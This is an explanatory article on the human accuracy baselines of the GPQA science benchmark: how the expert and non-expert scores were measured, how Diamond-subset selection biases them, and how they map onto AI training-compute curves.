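# GPQA human accuracies as points on AI training-compute curves

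## What GPQA is and what placing people on a compute curve means

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those subjects. David Rein and colleagues published it in November 2023 as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing AI models. They also gave it to two groups of people who held a PhD or were working towards one. Expert validators answered questions in their own field, while non-expert validators answered questions outside their field with free use of the web. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for certain errors, and the non-experts got 34%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

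Models' scores on GPQA have tended to rise with the amount of computation used to train them. People therefore often draw the two human accuracies as horizontal lines on a chart of scores against training computation, and ask how much more computation a model needs to get from the lower line to the upper one.

### The questions and the two groups of people

Each question poses a specialised problem with four answer choices, one of them correct. The problems require several steps of scientific reasoning, and their wording gives few clues to the answer. The questions are called "Google-proof" because their answers are hard to find by searching. Someone outside the field can look up every term in a question and still not know how the terms relate. The benchmark's creators ask people not to post the questions online, because a model trained on web text might then have seen the answers before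 the test.

Each GPQA question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25% on average, or 112 of the 448 questions. The non-experts' 34% is close to that floor. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75. By this estimate, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts, who scored 65%, knew about 53%. The estimate is crude because real people also rule out options they can see are wrong, but it gives a fair idea of how little the non-experts could do. Luck matters more on a shorter test. Researchers nearly always score models on the Diamond set, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, where blind guessing has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A score of 34% on that set is only about three standard deviations above chance.

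GPQA tests physicists on biology because of a research problem called scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise an AI system whose work they cannot check. Someone who asks a model a question beyond their own knowledge has no direct way to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein said scalable oversight was the main thing on his mind when he found existing tests inadequate. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes the benchmark's authors as hoping that it would help experts to "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities".

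To study this problem before such systems exist, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed using tasks on which human specialists succeed while unaided non-specialists and current models both fail. The non-specialists then try the tasks with a model's help, and researchers use the specialists' knowledge to check their answers. In a first trial, people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

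A test for such experiments needs both of GPQA's human scores. A high expert score is evidence that the questions have answers competent people agree on, and a low non-expert score is evidence that outsiders cannot find those answers themselves. Neither score was meant to mark a stage in AI progress. The non-experts had advanced scientific training and a web browser, so their 34% does not estimate how the general public would do. The gap between 34% and the experts' 65% is the difference between educated outsiders and specialists, which is much smaller than the full range of human ability.

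GPQA soon became a general measure of models' scientific ability. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the best scores are about 95%, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. Models have now passed through the range between the two human groups, and the remaining question is how much computation that took.

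### The terms on the computing side

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models and publishes their scores alongside estimates of compute, puts Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and its Llama 3.1-405B, from a year later, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. Ratios are more useful than differences for quantities this large. The second model took about 47 times as much compute as the first, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

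Most of the compute for models of that period went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct answers. The usual figures for training compute describe pretraining, and post-training can raise a model's score with little effect on those figures.

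A model may write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Testers can encourage or forbid this. Epoch AI asks models to think step by step before answering GPQA questions, whereas a sample prompt in the documentation for the *GPQA* test in Inspect, a British government toolkit for evaluating models, allows only a single letter. Training compute doesn't include the computation used for a chain of thought, because that happens when the model answers, after training has ended.

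People expect scores to follow compute in an orderly way because of scaling laws, which are experimentally observed patterns in how a model's performance changes with its size, the amount of data and the computing power used to train it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, stresses that these laws are useful to developers who want to know what a larger budget will buy before spending it. A chart of GPQA scores against compute shows a looser relationship than a scaling law, because its points are finished products from many companies, with different data, methods and dates.

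### The chart and the crossing points

The chart's horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase, and its vertical axis shows accuracy. Each model is one point, and a curve through the points gives the expected accuracy at a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's version is part of the public collection of benchmark results it opened in November 2024 (Epoch AI, 2024). On the Diamond set, Llama 2-70B scores 25%, exactly the chance level, and Llama 3.1-405B scores 51%. The second model's point is therefore 1.7 steps to the right of the first and 26 percentage points higher.

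Most models trained with less than about 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than chance, according to Denain (2025) in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. Beyond that point, accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Some small models score below the 25% expected from guessing because they fail to follow the format of the question. Mistral 7B, a small French model, scored 14%.

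Each human accuracy appears on the chart as a horizontal line, because the validators have no training compute in FLOP to plot on the horizontal axis. Estimates of how much computation a human brain performs do exist, but this exercise doesn't use them. Placing people on the compute curve means finding where the models' curve meets the human line and reading off the training compute at that point. This value, called the crossing point or C, describes the models, so C for the experts is the training compute at which models do as well on these questions as the experts did.

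Two lines give two crossing points, and the width of the human range, W, is the distance between them in orders of magnitude:

W = log₁₀(C_expert / C_non-expert)

In an invented example, models reach the non-experts' accuracy at 3 × 10²² FLOP and the experts' accuracy at 6 × 10²⁴. The second figure is 200 times the first, so the human range is about 2.3 orders of magnitude wide (log₁₀ 200 ≈ 2.3). If the training compute of leading models grew tenfold every two years and nothing else changed, they would cross this range in about 4.6 years.

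Because W depends only on a ratio, some errors cancel. If every compute estimate on the chart were three times too high, both crossing points would shift by the same factor and W would not change. Errors that affect large models more than small ones do not cancel. Neither do errors in the human accuracies, since raising the upper line from 65% to 74% moves only one crossing point. Where the curve is shallow, a small change in a line's height moves the crossing point a long way sideways, and the non-expert line lies just above the almost flat part of the curve.

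The crossing point also depends on whether one uses the first model to score above the line or the place where a fitted curve passes through it. A single model may cross early because its developers had better methods, or by chance, since the test has only 198 questions. A fitted curve averages out these effects but mixes models from different years. Denain points out that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outscore older ones with the same compute, so the crossing points for one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

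### Why the width matters

W matters because it bears on the pace of AI progress. If the human range is narrow, a modest increase in compute takes AI from an outsider's level to a specialist's, and there may be little time between the first systems that are of some use in a field and systems that match its experts. If the range is wide, moving from the outsider's level to the specialist's takes many rounds of larger and more expensive training, and people can observe the progress as it happens.

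Researchers first put the question in terms of years. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, collected cases in which machines had overtaken people and measured how long the machines took to pass through the human range. Draughts programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, and programs for the strategy game StarCraft took about 20 to go from beginner to a high professional level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* started from an invitation to outside researchers to find the time from the worst performance to average human skill, and from there to superhuman skill.

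Image recognition went much faster. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports on programs that sort photographs into categories, with five guesses allowed for each photograph. The programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and 3 more to reach that of a trained one. This case is the closest to GPQA because its two human levels also differ in preparation for one particular test.

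Years are an awkward unit for this purpose because they combine the difficulty of a stretch of progress with the speed at which money, chips and ideas arrived. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, separated the two. The report is about takeoff speed, which Davidson defined as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He measured the distance between those stages in compute, so the time is that distance divided by the rate at which compute grows. His best guess for the distance was 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. If compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, 4 orders of magnitude would take eight years, and less once AI began to speed up its own development. A fast takeoff would leave less time to respond to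 early signs of danger and to do safety research on systems resembling the dangerous ones.

Davidson used the width of the human range within a single field as one clue to that larger distance. In Go, according to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, an intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the world's best player on the Elo scale, which rates players by their game results. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, so four to nine doublings cover the range, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. The range looks very different in calendar time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. The two estimates start at different skill levels, but most of the discrepancy arises because Davidson's figure holds the method fixed,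 while for much of those 30 years nobody had a method as good as AlphaGo's.

Davidson accounted for better algorithms by measuring "effective compute", where doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of operations. The usual GPQA chart counts operations without adjusting for efficiency. A W from that chart should be used in Davidson's division only with care, because the growth rate and the distance must be in the same units.

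It is debatable whether the human range within one field is evidence about takeoff at all. Davidson treated it as a low estimate, because some kinds of work are much harder for AI than others and one field cannot capture that spread. A reviewer went further in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* and doubted that it was the right kind of evidence. The range could be far too small, for Davidson's reason, but it could also be far too large, because much of the human range in Go lies below the level at which anyone can earn a living from the game. Both objections apply to GPQA, because the test covers one narrow kind of task and its lower line marks people working outside their own subject, where hardly anyone would pay for their answers.

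## How the non-expert and expert accuracies were measured

Rein and colleagues gave GPQA to people mainly to check the questions. The two percentages now drawn as lines on charts are averages over those checks. Rein explained how the checks worked in a post on a New York University website, after critics on Twitter pointed out a mistake in a physics question.

### The validation procedure

A specialist wrote each question and its answer. An expert validator from the same field then tried to answer the question and commented on it. After one round of revision, a second expert validator tried to answer it, as did three non-expert validators with unrestricted access to the web. Specialists in each field answered each other's questions.

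The first expert validator got the disputed physics question wrong and then wrote, "I made a careless mistake, indeed", adding that a solver could have found the right answer by ruling out the others. The second expert validator noticed that part of the wording was technically incorrect, but only after the single round of revision had ended. One of the formulas also contained an error. Despite these flaws, a physicist who later wrote to Rein could still tell which option was right.

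The complete collection, which the team called the extended set, had 546 questions, according to *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which later tested a model on it. Filtering reduced it to the 448 questions of the published benchmark. Rein roughly budgeted 30 minutes to write each question, 15 minutes for each expert validation and 20 minutes for each non-expert validation. That adds up to two hours per question, at an average of almost $100 an hour. The total for 546 questions is about $109,000, close to the roughly $120,000 that Rein gives as the dataset's cost, excluding his own salary.

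The non-experts spent over 35 minutes per question on average, much longer than the budget allowed, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. With three non-experts per question, that comes to over an hour and three quarters of work on each. Their low score is therefore hard to attribute to lack of effort, a common problem in human comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks testers to state how much time people had, what resources they could use, what incentives they had and how long they actually spent. People with little reason to try will score too low, which makes a model look more capable, and more dangerous, than it is.

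By that standard, the expert score is less well supported than the non-expert score. Rein gives no figure for how long the experts actually took. If they kept to the planned 15 minutes, they spent less than half as long as the non-experts, and some would probably have done better with more time. Recruitment may also have lowered the score. Rein found it hard to hire people with deep expertise because most already have good jobs and don't need the extra income. A project like this has to rely on their interest in contributing to AI evaluation. The experts were qualified specialists willing to do the work, rather than the leading people in each field.

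### 34%, 65% and 74%

In all these figures, a correct answer is one that matches the question writer's. Rein specifies that the experts' 65% comes from the extended set, before any filtering. If every question received its two expert and three non-expert validations, the expert figure averages about 1,100 answers and the non-expert figure about 1,600. With that many answers, chance alone would shift either percentage by only a point or two. The percentages depend more on who was chosen to answer and what was counted as correct.

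When an expert disagrees with the writer, either of them may be wrong. The experts disagreed 35% of the time, so on the face of it up to about a third of the questions could contain mistakes. Rein thought the true share was lower, because the questions are hard and even experts in the same subfield can know different things. To find out how much lower, the team read all the expert validators' responses. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had said outright that they had made a mistake, or had described how they made it. The team counted those cases as agreement:

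65% + (0.25 × 35%) ≈ 74%

Other works sometimes misreport this step. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the 74% as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed. In Rein's account, the flaws were in the experts' answers, and the questions stayed in the count. A passage from the original GPQA paper, quoted in From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, supports this account. It attributes the errors to the questions' "sheer difficulty" and calls the 74% "expert agreement". The figure estimates how many of the questions have an answer that specialists accept, and is not a score that anyone got on the test.

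The correction relies on experts judging their own mistakes after seeing the official answer. Some may have accepted that answer too readily and admitted to a mistake they didn't make. Others may have made a mistake without admitting it, and the team gave no credit for those cases, which makes the figure more conservative. The correction adds back wrong answers that experts attributed to their own mistakes, but it doesn't subtract right answers that they reached by luck or bad reasoning. Rein accepts that such lucky or badly reasoned answers exist and guesses that they are rare, though he had no measurement of them.

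Non-experts get no similar allowance, because the correction was meant to check whether the questions were sound, and a non-expert who sees the official answer can't judge whether it is right. Models get none either. Testers compare the model's chosen option with the answer key and give no credit for accepting the right answer after seeing it. Such credit would weaken the test, since agreeing with an answer is much easier than finding it.

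Comparing models' scores with the 74% line therefore holds the experts to a more lenient standard than the models. A model that scores 70% on the same questions has outscored the experts when both are marked the same way, even though its point lies below that line. For a comparison of performance, 65% is the right figure. The best argument for the 74% line is that it approximates what the experts could have done with more time and care, and their short time budget gives that argument some force. But models make careless errors too, and a fair comparison on those terms would have to discount those as well.

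Rein instead used the 74% as a rough ceiling. If specialists don't agree on the other 26% of the extended set, some of those questions may have a wrong official answer or no right answer. A model that scores well above 74% on that set may be getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. This is less of a worry for the Diamond set, because the team selected its questions for expert agreement. That selection also means the human figures from the extended set don't apply to the Diamond set.

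### Allowing for guesses

Correcting for blind guessing lowers the non-experts' accuracy to 12%, the experts' to 53%, and the 74% figure to 65%. It raises the ratio of expert to non-expert accuracy from about two to more than four.

The correction changes how large the gap looks but not where the crossing points are. It applies to models in the same way as to people, so a model that matches the experts before the correction still matches them after it.

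Partial knowledge makes scores near the lower line harder to interpret. Someone who could never identify the right answer, but could always rule out one wrong option, would score 33%. The non-experts, who scored 34%, may have worked out about one answer in eight and guessed the rest at random, or they may have solved almost nothing and had a slight sense of which options were implausible. Likewise, a model that scores 34% may have acquired only a weak ability to eliminate options, and calling that the competence of an educated outsider would overstate it.

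### Whose scores the lines represent

Each of the two human lines combines several groups of people. *Search-o1*, by Li and colleagues, breaks down the GPQA team's human results on the extended set by profession and compares them with the scores of a language model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The paper tests the model alone and as part of its own system, also called Search-o1, which lets the model search the web while it reasons and condenses the pages it finds. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

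| Questions in | Physicists | Chemists | Biologists | QwQ-32B-Preview | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 57.9 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 61.7 | 68.7 |
| Chemistry | 31.6 | 72.6 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 40.7 |
| Biology | 42.0 | 45.6 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 69.5 |
| All three | 39.9 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 57.9 |

The 65% line shows the pooled accuracy of people answering questions in their own field (physicists on physics, chemists on chemistry and biologists on biology). The simple average of those three scores is 66.5%. The 34% line shows the pooled accuracy for the six pairings in which people answered questions in one of the other two fields, and the simple average of those scores is 35.5%. Small differences between these averages and the published figures are expected because the groups did not all answer the same number of questions.

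No profession scored close to 65% across all three sciences. The chemists did best, with 49%, and the biologists did worst, with 37%. The expert line therefore describes a panel in which every question goes to the right specialist, whereas a model has to answer every question itself. A line showing when models overtook a typical scientist who answers the whole test would be at about 42%, the average of the three professions' overall scores, which is much closer to the non-expert line than to the expert one.

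The choice between these lines can reverse a conclusion. Li and colleagues report that Search-o1 outperforms human experts overall, because its 57.9% is higher than the overall score of any of the three professions, but it is lower than the panel's 65%. A student with a single adviser for all three sciences would have done better with Search-o1 than with any of these scientists, while a university that could send each question to the right department would have done better with its own staff.

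An overall score can also hide large weaknesses. QwQ-32B-Preview scored slightly higher than the physicists in physics, but only about half as high as the chemists in chemistry. Such a model could reach 65% overall by becoming excellent at physics while chemists still beat it easily in chemistry. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's benchmarking team, says one of GPQA's strengths is that the experts tried each other's questions, which shows how hard the chemistry is for physicists. The physicists scored 31.6% in chemistry, equivalent to knowing about 9% of the answers after correcting for guessing.

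In the table, physicists score 26 points lower in chemistry than in physics, chemists score 38 points lower in physics than in chemistry, and biologists score 40 points lower in chemistry than in biology. Each profession supplies both experts and non-experts with the same level of training, so general ability can hardly explain the gap between the two human lines. The difference is specialised knowledge, including the sense of how to approach a problem that comes with years in a field.

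The gap between expert and non-expert accuracy is 31 points partly because the team aimed to make the questions Google-proof. Non-experts would have scored higher on easier questions, which would have raised the lower line. The gap therefore reflects how well the question writers met that aim, as well as how far specialists are ahead of other scientists.

For similar reasons, the common description of GPQA scores as "PhD-level" needs care. Burnham is confident that models with high scores can answer other questions of the same type, which is a narrower claim than saying they can do a scientist's work. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, which tests what AI systems can do, discussed such claims on the interview show Machine Learning Street Talk. According to The Transcript Desk's transcript, she recalled that a few years ago benchmarks supposedly put models at PhD level, while people who tried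 to use them for real tasks found them unhelpful.

### Knowledge or reasoning

If the gap between the human groups comes from specialised knowledge, GPQA may measure little else, an objection raised in From the New World. The GPQA team defined a good question as one that capable people from other fields could not solve, so in the article's view the test measures "highly specific domain expertise" by construction. The article argues that companies misdescribe GPQA when they present it as a reasoning benchmark, with Anthropic as its main example, and that a high score is no evidence that a model reasons better than people do.

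A more technical version of the complaint is about search. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether models could assign the right level of confidence to scientific statements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 49% of the time unaided and 89% with web search, so most of what had looked like poor judgement was a lack of evidence. The paper warns that missing knowledge could also look like weak reasoning on tests such as GPQA.

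Search helps much less on GPQA, however. *Search-o1*, by Li and colleagues, reports that QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the extended set rose from 52% to 55% with ten web documents per question, and to 58% with the full Search-o1 system. The human non-experts scored only 34% with the whole web and more than half an hour per question, so access to facts is evidently not enough to answer these questions.

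One reason is that many of the questions take several steps. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) suggests that many of the physics problems need a series of fairly simple mathematical steps, while the chemistry and biology problems seem to depend more on knowledge or on field-specific procedures, such as breaking down a reaction. A comment on From the New World's article also gives this reply some support. The commenter, who has a PhD in organic chemistry, suspected that most chemists with that degree would have to write out all the possible structures to get one GPQA question right, and might get it wrong even then.

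Other evidence is less favourable to the reply. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that the questions often combine knowledge with logical reasoning, but reports that asking models to write out their working has not consistently raised their scores. If reasoning were the main obstacle, one would expect writing out the working to help. However, this finding is about prompting, and models specifically trained to reason do improve on GPQA.

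The most direct evidence comes from *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) supplied knowledge and reasoning separately to two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. To supply knowledge, they extracted general facts, such as definitions and mechanisms, from the written working of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, leaving out anything that referred to the particular question. They put these facts before the question and asked the small model to answer. To improve reasoning, they trained the small models on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics and science.

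The Qwen model scored 35% on its own, almost the same as the human non-experts. It scored 47% with the facts, 41% with the reasoning training and 54% with both. The Llama model scored 28% on its own, 44% with the facts, 39% with the training and 55% with both. The facts helped more than the training, which supports the critics. But the training still helped when the models already had the facts, which would be hard to explain if GPQA tested only knowledge.

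The effect of the facts is harder to interpret because they came from a strong model's attempt at the same question, so they also showed the small model which facts were relevant. The researchers checked the facts from 300 worked solutions and found none that gave away the answer, but they acknowledge that a short list of the right facts narrows the search. When they gave the Qwen model facts from its own working instead, its score didn't improve.

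Another result suggests that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. Training on mathematics, with no additional science, raised the Qwen model's score to 39%. The researchers quizzed the model, before and after this training, on the scientific facts that the trained version used in its GPQA answers. The two versions scored 72% and 73%. The training had taught the model hardly any of these facts but had made it better at recalling relevant facts it already had.

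This fits the human results well. Part of what a chemist learns is how to choose the fact a problem calls for, and a web browser does not supply that skill. It also means that models can close the gap in a different way from people. The two human groups had similar general training and differed mainly in subject knowledge, while models can differ in both knowledge and reasoning. The Qwen model covered about 60% of the gap between the non-expert and expert lines using facts supplied from outside and some extra training, without any new pretraining.

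## Why the Diamond subset needs its own human figures

The 65% and 34% lines come from people who answered the 546 questions of the extended set, while researchers nearly always score models on the 198 Diamond questions. This mismatch matters because the GPQA team chose the Diamond questions based on how the human validators had answered them, rather than at random, so the validators' scores on those questions partly reflect the selection.

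### The selection rule

According to Vals AI, a question qualified for the Diamond set if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives much the same rule and specifies that both experts had to be right.

That rule alone would put the experts' accuracy on the Diamond set at 100%. The reported figure is 81.2%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for AI (HAI). It is lower because the team also kept questions that one expert answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear, demonstrable mistake. Each of these questions adds one right and one wrong answer to the experts' total.

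Two experts answered each of the 198 Diamond questions, and 81.2% of their answers were right, so about 74 of the 396 were wrong. No Diamond question can have two wrong expert answers, so one expert must have been wrong on about 74 questions, more than a third of the subset.

The commonly cited accuracy for non-experts on Diamond is about 22%. This figure is less well documented than the experts' and should count as unconfirmed, but it is possible, unlike the familiar 34%. If no more than one of three non-experts answered any Diamond question correctly, their accuracy on the set can't exceed 33.3%. *All evaluations*, a list of tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, nevertheless gives human accuracies of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on the 198 Diamond questions.

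### How selection alone lowers the non-experts' score

A score of 22% is below chance, which seems implausible for people with scientific training and a web browser. Selection can produce such a score even if none of them would do worse than chance without it.

Suppose every non-expert had a 34% chance of getting every question right, so that no question was harder than any other. All three would miss a given question with probability 0.66³, or 28.7%. Exactly one would get it right with probability 3 × 0.34 × 0.66², or 44.4%. The rule keeps the questions in both groups, which make up 73.2% of the total. The non-experts got a third of the answers right in the 44.4% and none in the 28.7%, so their accuracy on the kept questions is

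(44.4% ÷ 3) / 73.2% ≈ 20%

These people know as much as before. If a new group of equally able non-experts answered the kept questions, they would score 34%, because in this example the kept questions are no harder than the ones the team dropped. The original group just had bad luck on them. Likewise, if someone repeatedly tosses three fair coins and writes down only the rounds with at most one head, 25% of the recorded tosses will be heads.

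If non-experts have a probability p of answering a question correctly, their accuracy on the questions kept by this selection is p/(1 + 2p). Blind guessers (p = 25%) would score 16.7%. A score of 22% corresponds to p = 39%, so the non-experts who got it probably had some relevant knowledge.

Real questions differ in difficulty, and the selection rule will have picked some that are harder for non-experts, which would lower a new group's score too. Requiring experts to agree would tend to raise it, because this removes badly made questions on which a sensible non-expert had little chance of matching the official answer. Only testing a new group of non-experts on the Diamond questions could show the net effect.

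The 22% is also useless as a line on a compute chart. A model that guesses at random already scores above it, so there is no crossing point.

### The matching bias for experts

Selection raises the experts' score for the same reason. Suppose each of the two experts had an independent 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Both would be right on 42.3% of questions, and exactly one would be right on 45.5%. If the mistaken expert admitted the error on a quarter of these split questions, the same share as in the extended set's disagreements, the subset would keep those too, adding 11.4% of all questions. The experts' accuracy on the kept questions would then be 89%, compared with 65% on the full set.

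The actual figure, 81.2%, is lower because the subset includes more split questions than this example assumes. This is not surprising, because when one expert agrees with the writer, the question is probably sound and the other expert's wrong answer is more likely to be a plain mistake.

If luck affects the two groups independently, the two filters together would keep 39% of the 546 questions, or about 214, which is close to the actual 198. This shows how much luck could contribute, though it doesn't show that the questions were all equally hard. In the example, the gap between experts and non-experts grows from 31 percentage points to 69 without any change in what either group knows. The reported gap on the Diamond set is about 59 points.

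Experts would probably do somewhat better on the Diamond set than on the extended set, because the team tried to exclude questions with wrong or disputed answers from Diamond. Experts' true accuracy on Diamond should therefore be between 65% and 81.2%.

The rule for choosing Diamond questions uses only human answers, and it favours questions that the original experts got right. It therefore inflates those experts' accuracy on the subset, but not the models' accuracy. A fair comparison needs experts whose answers were not used to choose the questions.

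### OpenAI's test of new experts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of its reasoning model o1, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions and that o1 outscored them. The text doesn't give the experts' score. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, which quotes an article in the journal *Nature*, puts it at "just under 70%".

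The exact figure is probably 69.7%, which appears elsewhere as a human baseline for the Diamond set. It equals 138 correct answers out of 198, which would fit a test with one answer per question. If OpenAI ran the test that way, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. The extended set's 65% and 74% are both within 1.5 standard errors of 69.7%, while 81.2% is 3.5 away. We would expect this drop from 81.2% if selection had inflated the original experts' score, although OpenAI's recruits may also have been less able or had less time.

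It is hard to tell which, because OpenAI published so little about the test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, testers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, their specific fields and how they were recruited. Small groups give noisy results, and readers can't interpret a comparison with experts without knowing what kind of experts took part. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the participants were experts with PhDs. It didn't say how many there were, how long they had, whether they could search the web or whether they answered only in their own fields.

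Most of OpenAI's experts must have been answering questions in or near their own fields. In the original validation, no profession scored above 49% across all three sciences, so PhDs given questions at random across subjects would have been very unlikely to reach 70%. It is unclear how close the questions were to each expert's specialty, which matters because a physicist who works in one branch of physics may do poorly in another.

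OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, since it ran the human test and was selling the model. It announced that o1 was the first model to beat human experts on the test, which is true if the expert baseline is about 70%. If the baseline is 81.2%, o1 fell just short, and Stanford HAI names o3, a later OpenAI model, as the first to beat it. There is no sign that OpenAI chose weak experts to get this result, and its figure is close to what the original validation would suggest. But it published too little about the human test for anyone else to repeat it.

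### How the lines get mixed up

Several human figures now circulate without clear sources. The British government's Inspect developers give two on one documentation page. At the top, they give 65% as the accuracy of experts with PhD-level training. In the notes below their own Diamond results, they give 69.7% as the human expert baseline and credit it to the GPQA paper.

That number probably did not come from the paper. It matches none of the expert figures from the original validation but fits the description of OpenAI's test ten months later. A reader who trusted the note would think that the benchmark's creators had measured this score under their own documented procedure.

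OpenAI was similarly unclear about the history in December 2025, when it compared GPT-4's score at the benchmark's release with an "expert baseline of 70%". It didn't say which set of questions the baseline covered or mention its own 2024 test. If the baseline came from that test, nobody had measured it when GPQA came out.

A wrong label can change whether a model appears to beat the human experts. In Inspect's table, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, which is above an expert line at 69.7% but well below one at 81.2%, the original experts' accuracy on those questions.

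### Flawed questions and the highest meaningful score

Some Diamond questions probably still have a wrong official answer, or no clearly right answer, despite the filter for expert agreement. These questions limit models' scores and bias the comparison with the original experts in the experts' favor. For every Diamond question, including the flawed ones, at least one expert matched the official answer. When that answer is wrong, a model that works out the right one gets no credit.

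Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors without relying on specialists. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and estimated each model's overall ability from its answers. For each question, they then tested whether stronger models matched the official answer more or less often than weaker ones. Stronger models should match it more often on a sound question, so the official answer is suspect if they match it less often. Across the seven benchmarks, a group of strong models judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions.

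The method could assess 165 Diamond questions, and six of them looked suspicious. Land and Bikel had no specialists to check those six, and they treated all the official answers as correct when measuring the method's accuracy. If the general error rates held here too, about five of the six and about five of the other 159 would be flawed, or roughly 6% of the total. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed at the flawed ones would then score about 96%.

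This estimate could be too low. The method excludes questions on which all the models gave the same answer, so it could miss an official answer so wrong that no model chose it. It could also miss errors that strong models reproduce because they saw the answers in training. The estimate could be too high if some questions look suspicious only because they are too difficult for today's best models.

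In *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an independent researcher reports that at least 26% of Diamond questions are defective because of factual errors, missing parameters or copying mistakes. The researcher started with questions that models kept failing, then checked them using two AI models as judges, calculations in code and manual review. The researcher has published the code and data, so others can check individual cases.

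The total is hard to believe, however. The original validation suggested that up to 26% of the extended set might be flawed, and that was before the team filtered for expert agreement. For 26% of the Diamond set to be flawed, the filter would have had to leave the share of flawed questions almost unchanged. Models' scores are even stronger evidence against the total. If 26% of the official answers were unreachable except by guessing, a model that got everything else right would average 80.5%. On Vals AI's list, 67 of the 138 entries score higher than that.

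The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scores 95.45%, equivalent to 189 of the 198 questions. If 51 questions were defective, it would have to match the official answer on at least 42 of them, where guessing would yield about 13. That could happen if most of the defects were harmless, such as misprints a careful reader can see past. Memorised answers could also contribute. But harmless defects don't lower the ceiling, however many there are.

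The best scores and Land and Bikel's results both suggest a ceiling of around 95%. All the human lines are well below that, so flawed questions affect the top of a Diamond chart much more than they affect the points where the AI curves cross the human lines.

### The human lines compared

The table lists the lines that a chart might use, including the 42% average for scientists who answer questions in all three subjects.

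| Accuracy | Who answered | Questions | Main defects as a line on a Diamond chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (unconfirmed) | Original non-experts | Diamond | Selection pushed it down, and it is below chance level |
| 34% | Original non-experts | Extended | Wrong set of questions; higher than the Diamond rule allows for the people who were tested |
| 42% | Average of physicists, chemists and biologists, each answering in all three fields | Extended | Wrong set of questions; describes a typical scientist, not a specialist |
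| 65% | Original experts in their own fields | Extended | Wrong set of questions, with more flawed ones |
| About 70% (probably 69.7%) | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Number of people, fields, time and resources unpublished |
| 74% | Original experts, with acknowledged mistakes counted as agreement | Extended | Wrong set of questions; more lenient marking than models get |
| 81.2% | Original experts | Diamond | Selection pushed it up |

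OpenAI's 70% is the best figure for the expert line. Although it is poorly documented, it was measured on the Diamond questions, with experts whose answers did not affect which questions were selected. A good chart would also show 81.2% as a high estimate, because a model that scores above it has exceeded all of these estimates of expert accuracy.

No non-expert figure fits the Diamond subset well. The 34% is the best guess at how a new group of non-experts would score on the Diamond questions, but a chart that uses it should state that it comes from the extended set. The true value could easily be several points higher or lower, and it falls in the part of the chart where models have barely risen above chance.

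## How model scores and training compute are estimated

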